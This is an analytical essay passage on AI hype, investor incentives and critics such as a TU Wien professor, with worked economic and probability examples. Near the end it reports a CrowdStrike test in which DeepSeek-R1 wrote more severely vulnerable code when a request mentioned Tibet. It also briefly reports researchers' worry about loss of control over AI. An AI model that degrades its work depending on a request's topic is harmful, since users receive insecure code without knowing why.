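Schools would therefore have to teach the habit, but Purgathofer thinks that most Austrian teachers lack the means for such lessons "in every sense". In the academic year 2022/23, the teacher training colleges offered 53 courses on AI with 2,670 participants, according to a document published by the Austrian Parliament. Austria has roughly 120,000 school teachers, so at most about 2% of them attended. Upper Austria's public college had 727 participants and Salzburg's had 12. These figures are from ChatGPT's first year and don't show how well prepared teachers were in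 2026.

For *Higher education in the times of ChatGPT*, a thesis at TU Wien, Lackner (2024) interviewed educators there and surveyed students and staff. Lackner similarly concluded that universities should for now teach about ChatGPT rather than with it, and identified resources as the most critical obstacle. Hour-long conversations with students also require resources, so universities with the largest courses will find it hardest to stop relying on finished texts, even though they have the most reason to.

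## Overstated claims about AI and who profits from them

People call it hype when public claims about a technology go beyond the evidence. Such claims may be false, or they may extend a true result to cases it doesn't cover. People also use the word when a company's market price is higher than its likely earnings justify. These faults often occur together, but each can occur alone.

DoNotPay, an American company, advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, objected that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's. Without such tests the claim was baseless, whether or not anyone had invested in the company. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

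Face analysis shows how a true result can mislead. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A company that tested its program mostly on lighter-skinned men could truthfully report excellent accuracy, but customers would be wrong to assume the figure held for everyone.

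Cisco makes equipment that directs traffic on the internet, and in March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Its equipment worked, and its yearly revenue has since tripled. But the shares lost more than 80% of their value and didn't return to their old record until December 2025. A standard formula for the price of a share helps explain how this can happen:

$$P=\frac{D}{r-g}$$

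Here *D* is next year's payout to the shareholder, *r* the yearly return investors demand and *g* the rate at which they expect the payout to grow. If they demand 8% and expect 4% growth, the share is worth 25 times the payout. If they expect 6% growth, it is worth 50 times the payout. A small change in investors' expectations can therefore double or halve the price even if the product stays the same.

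The Bank of England has warned of financial risks of this kind in AI, partly because companies are borrowing heavily to invest in it. The largest cloud companies, for example, issue bonds to pay for data centres. Financing can also be circular. A chip maker might invest $10 billion in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker can report $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer.

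The Bank also considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, and said they depended on AI delivering the expected profits. This is evidence about prices and debts, not about how well AI works. AI could work very well and still earn too little to repay the bonds, for instance if competition keeps it cheap.

Some critics called AI a bubble much earlier. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, published by Locus Online in late 2023, the writer Cory Doctorow points to the AI billboards along the highway south of San Francisco and to business plans that mention AI although the business has none. These examples show excitement, but whether investors are paying too much depends on earnings. His more useful point is that some bubbles leave something behind. The fibre-optic cables of the dot-com years carried traffic long after the companies that laid them went bankrupt. AI chips age faster than cables,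 so less of this investment might survive a crash.

### Purgathofer on investors and empires

Purgathofer comments most clearly on money in a post of 17 February 2026. He praises someone else's account of "the dilemmas created by an overly excited money sector" but does not name the dilemmas. He adds that the people responsible "will afterwards own huge yachts" and that no amount of "told you so" will change that.

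The complaint is about who bears the losses. Suppose a fund puts €1 billion of its clients' money into AI companies, with a 30% chance of tripling it and a 70% chance of losing everything. On average only €900 million comes back, so it is a bad bet for the clients. But a manager who takes a fifth of any profit has a 30% chance of earning €400 million and risks none of their own money. Founders who keep their shares are less certain to get rich, because they lose money in a crash too.

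A day earlier, Purgathofer had linked to an essay called "The empire always falls", apparently as a sequel to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. In that 2025 book, Hao, an American journalist, compares companies such as OpenAI to colonial empires that take other people's resources and labour in the name of progress. The essay opens with a Roman of 117 AD who can hardly imagine a world without the empire. The comparison with Rome is mostly about power, since Rome's power was real even though it didn't last. Purgathofer added no comment, so the post shows little beyond his interest in the essay.

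His February 2023 slides end with the question "Where in the curve are we?", which doesn't specify the curve. He may have meant the "hype cycle" of the consultancy Gartner, in which expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse, and later recover to a realistic level. Or he may have meant the S-curve, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near a limit.

Expectations were close to their peak, where Gartner placed generative AI that August, but performance was still at an early stage, as the olympiad medals of 2025 show. Nobody could have known this from the performance curve at the time, because the early part of such a curve looks almost exactly like growth without a limit. In the usual mathematical version, something that has reached 5% of its limit still grows at 95% of its original rate.

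Purgathofer's views on jobs and politics are less well documented. The notes to the May 2024 podcast and the title of the January 2025 talk on AI in personnel management, which TU Wien lists, mention such topics but not what he thinks about them. No press statement by him on the marketing of AI was found.

### The argument from incentives

The post about yachts fits a common argument against the AI industry. The argument is that people who profit from belief in a technology shape what the public hears about it, so the public should discount their claims.

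The premise is well supported. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined company websites, New York Times articles, and blog posts and interviews by prominent Silicon Valley figures. He found that these figures and a media frenzy together drove the hype about chatbots, and that the public and politicians helped spread it. So journalists who own no shares in OpenAI can spread its claims too. In an August 2025 interview with Profil, Sarah Spiekermann of Vienna's business university said that a consulting firm can justify a fee of €500,000 only by promising to save the client at least a million. She thinks this is why companies use AI to cut costs when it could help their employees do better work.

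How much to discount a seller's claim depends on how likely the seller would be to make it if the product didn't work. Suppose a product has an even chance of working. An independent tester reports success for 90% of products that work and 10% of those that don't, so a good report raises the chance to 90%. A seller praises every product that works and 80% of those that don't, so the seller's praise raises the chance only to about 56%. If the seller praised everything, the chance would stay at 50%, so a motive can be a good reason to ignore a claim but not to believe the opposite.

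The remedy is to have claims checked by someone with no motive to overstate them. This works well for a mathematical proof or a program that has to pass tests, but badly for forecasts, because nobody can check today what AI will do in 2030.

Critics who attract readers by attacking AI also have a reason to exaggerate its failures, just as sellers have a reason to hide them. *Anti-AI hyperbole*, a post on Doug Belshaw's blog, quotes Ed Zitron, a well-known critic of AI hype who also runs a public relations firm for technology companies. Zitron wrote that OpenAI's models prove "unable to match even the dumbest human beings alive", a claim that is easy to check and false.

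### Warnings from insiders

The discount is harder to apply when the heads of AI companies warn about their own products. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had warned of the end of humanity, and in ÖAW's *KI*, three researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences respond by pointing to dangers that already exist. Normally, a seller who admits that a product is dangerous is more credible than one who praises it. Spiekermann doubts that this applies here, because "any publicity is good publicity". A warning that AI could overpower humanity also suggests that it is extremely capable.

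She accuses only some of those who warn about AI of seeking profit or attention. But she says all of them, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, rely on a partly refuted theory that the brain works like an artificial neural network. Her best point, which would hold even if nobody were making money, is that none of these "gurus" has explained what in their data suggests a superintelligence is coming.

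Her other reasons are weaker. She says hardly any of her colleagues believe dead matter could come to life or become conscious, but software can do damage without being conscious, as computer viruses do. She also says language models can only associate and cannot think. If thinking means reliable, flexible performance, their results on new mathematical problems are evidence against this. Spiekermann has something to promote too, so the argument from incentives is a reason to trust her claims slightly less. At the time she was about to launch a foundation, and in the interview she recommends "value-based engineering", a design method she champions.

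Commercial motives don't explain Hinton's warnings well, since he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. In a lecture at TU Wien in October 2026, he again called for regulation and carefully chosen training data, according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026). News.at's *KI-Kontrollverlust schreitet durch rasante Entwicklung rasch voran* (2026) reports that researchers at an Austrian media briefing that month considered the speed of development a real problem and thought the loss of control could soon reach a worrying level.

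People who dismiss every strong claim about AI as marketing may therefore be unprepared when one comes true. A conference that had not taken the idea of AI-written research seriously in 2023 would have seen no need to change its rules, but by 2026 the STOC committee was changing its rules because of such research.

Preparing can make sense even for someone who thinks the claim is probably false. If preparation costs €1 million and being unprepared would cost €20 million, preparing is worthwhile when the claim has more than a 5% chance of being true. But anyone can use this reasoning to justify almost any expense by naming a large enough disaster. The probability has to come from evidence, so Spiekermann's question about the data applies here too.

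### Harm from systems that work well enough

In their 2025 essay *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer object to the word "hype" from the political left. They define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something, or soon will, when it can't. They agree that it is common and that people should correct it. But they think the worst harms come from what powerful people use AI for, and that "hardly any problem would be solved" if the exaggeration disappeared.

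One of their examples is propaganda, for which a tool that makes convincing images without regard to truth is good enough. Another is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to cancel foreigners' visas over what they have said. If the aim is to deport many people and frighten the rest into silence, mistakes don't hinder it and may even help, because nobody can be sure of being safe. When agents came to arrest Mahmoud Khalil over a student visa and learned that he was a permanent resident, they arrested him anyway.

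The example shows that proof of an error may not stop an official who doesn't care, but it can still matter to a judge, so checking accuracy is worthwhile. Blix and Glimmer cite Buolamwini and Gebru's study as evidence that face recognition misidentifies Black people more often. That stretches the result, because the study tested how well software guesses someone's gender, which is a different task from recognising them. Later tests by NIST, the American standards institute, did find that many programs produced more false matches for Black faces.

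Their third example is wages, which they argue employers can push down with even mediocre AI, just as cheap furniture took over much of the market without being as good. Suppose a translator's work is worth €5,000 a month to an agency, while software that costs €500 does work worth €3,500. The agency would make €3,000 with the software, so it will not pay the translator more than €2,000. If a salesman convinces the agency that the software is as good as the translator, that limit falls to €500. Blix and Glimmer are right that the software lowers the wage even if nobody exaggerates. But the exaggeration costs the translator another €1,500 a month, and correcting it would remove that part of the loss.

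Much of what Purgathofer says about AI is not subject to their criticism, because it concerns tools that work. He wrote *Empfehlungen zum Einsatz generativer AI-Systeme*, a set of teaching recommendations for TU Wien, with Hunold, Lackner and three others. It compares learning to going to the gym, where machines that made the exercise easy would be pointless. It also lists problems to discuss with students, including energy use, low-wage work on training data, privacy, and unequal access between those who pay and those who don't. These problems would remain even if companies advertised honestly.

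The abstract of *open science, open source, open society* (2026), a talk Purgathofer gave in May, goes further. According to the abstract, funding constraints and the demands of publishing have led to a scientific practice far removed from open, critical discourse, and text-generating AI reduces this practice "to absurdity". AI could do that only if it wrote well enough to pass. The abstract also describes scientists as "amid the ruins" of the mechanisms meant to guarantee integrity. This overstates the evidence, since conferences and universities are still adapting their mechanisms.

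The label "hype critic" therefore fits his post about investors but doesn't fit his warnings well. He warned about insecure code written by AI only three days after the post about yachts. The two posts are compatible because investors can expect too much profit from a technology while the public worries too little about its faults.

The warning about code needs as much scrutiny as a sales pitch, because it rests on a test by CrowdStrike, which sells protection against insecure software and so profits from concern about it. Purgathofer was alarmed that 27.2% of programs had severe vulnerabilities, but this figure was for DeepSeek-R1 when the request mentioned Tibet, and it doesn't show that other models react the same way. The mention of Tibet had raised the rate by almost half, so the rate without it was about 19%. This lower rate is more worrying for most users because it applies to ordinary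 requests.
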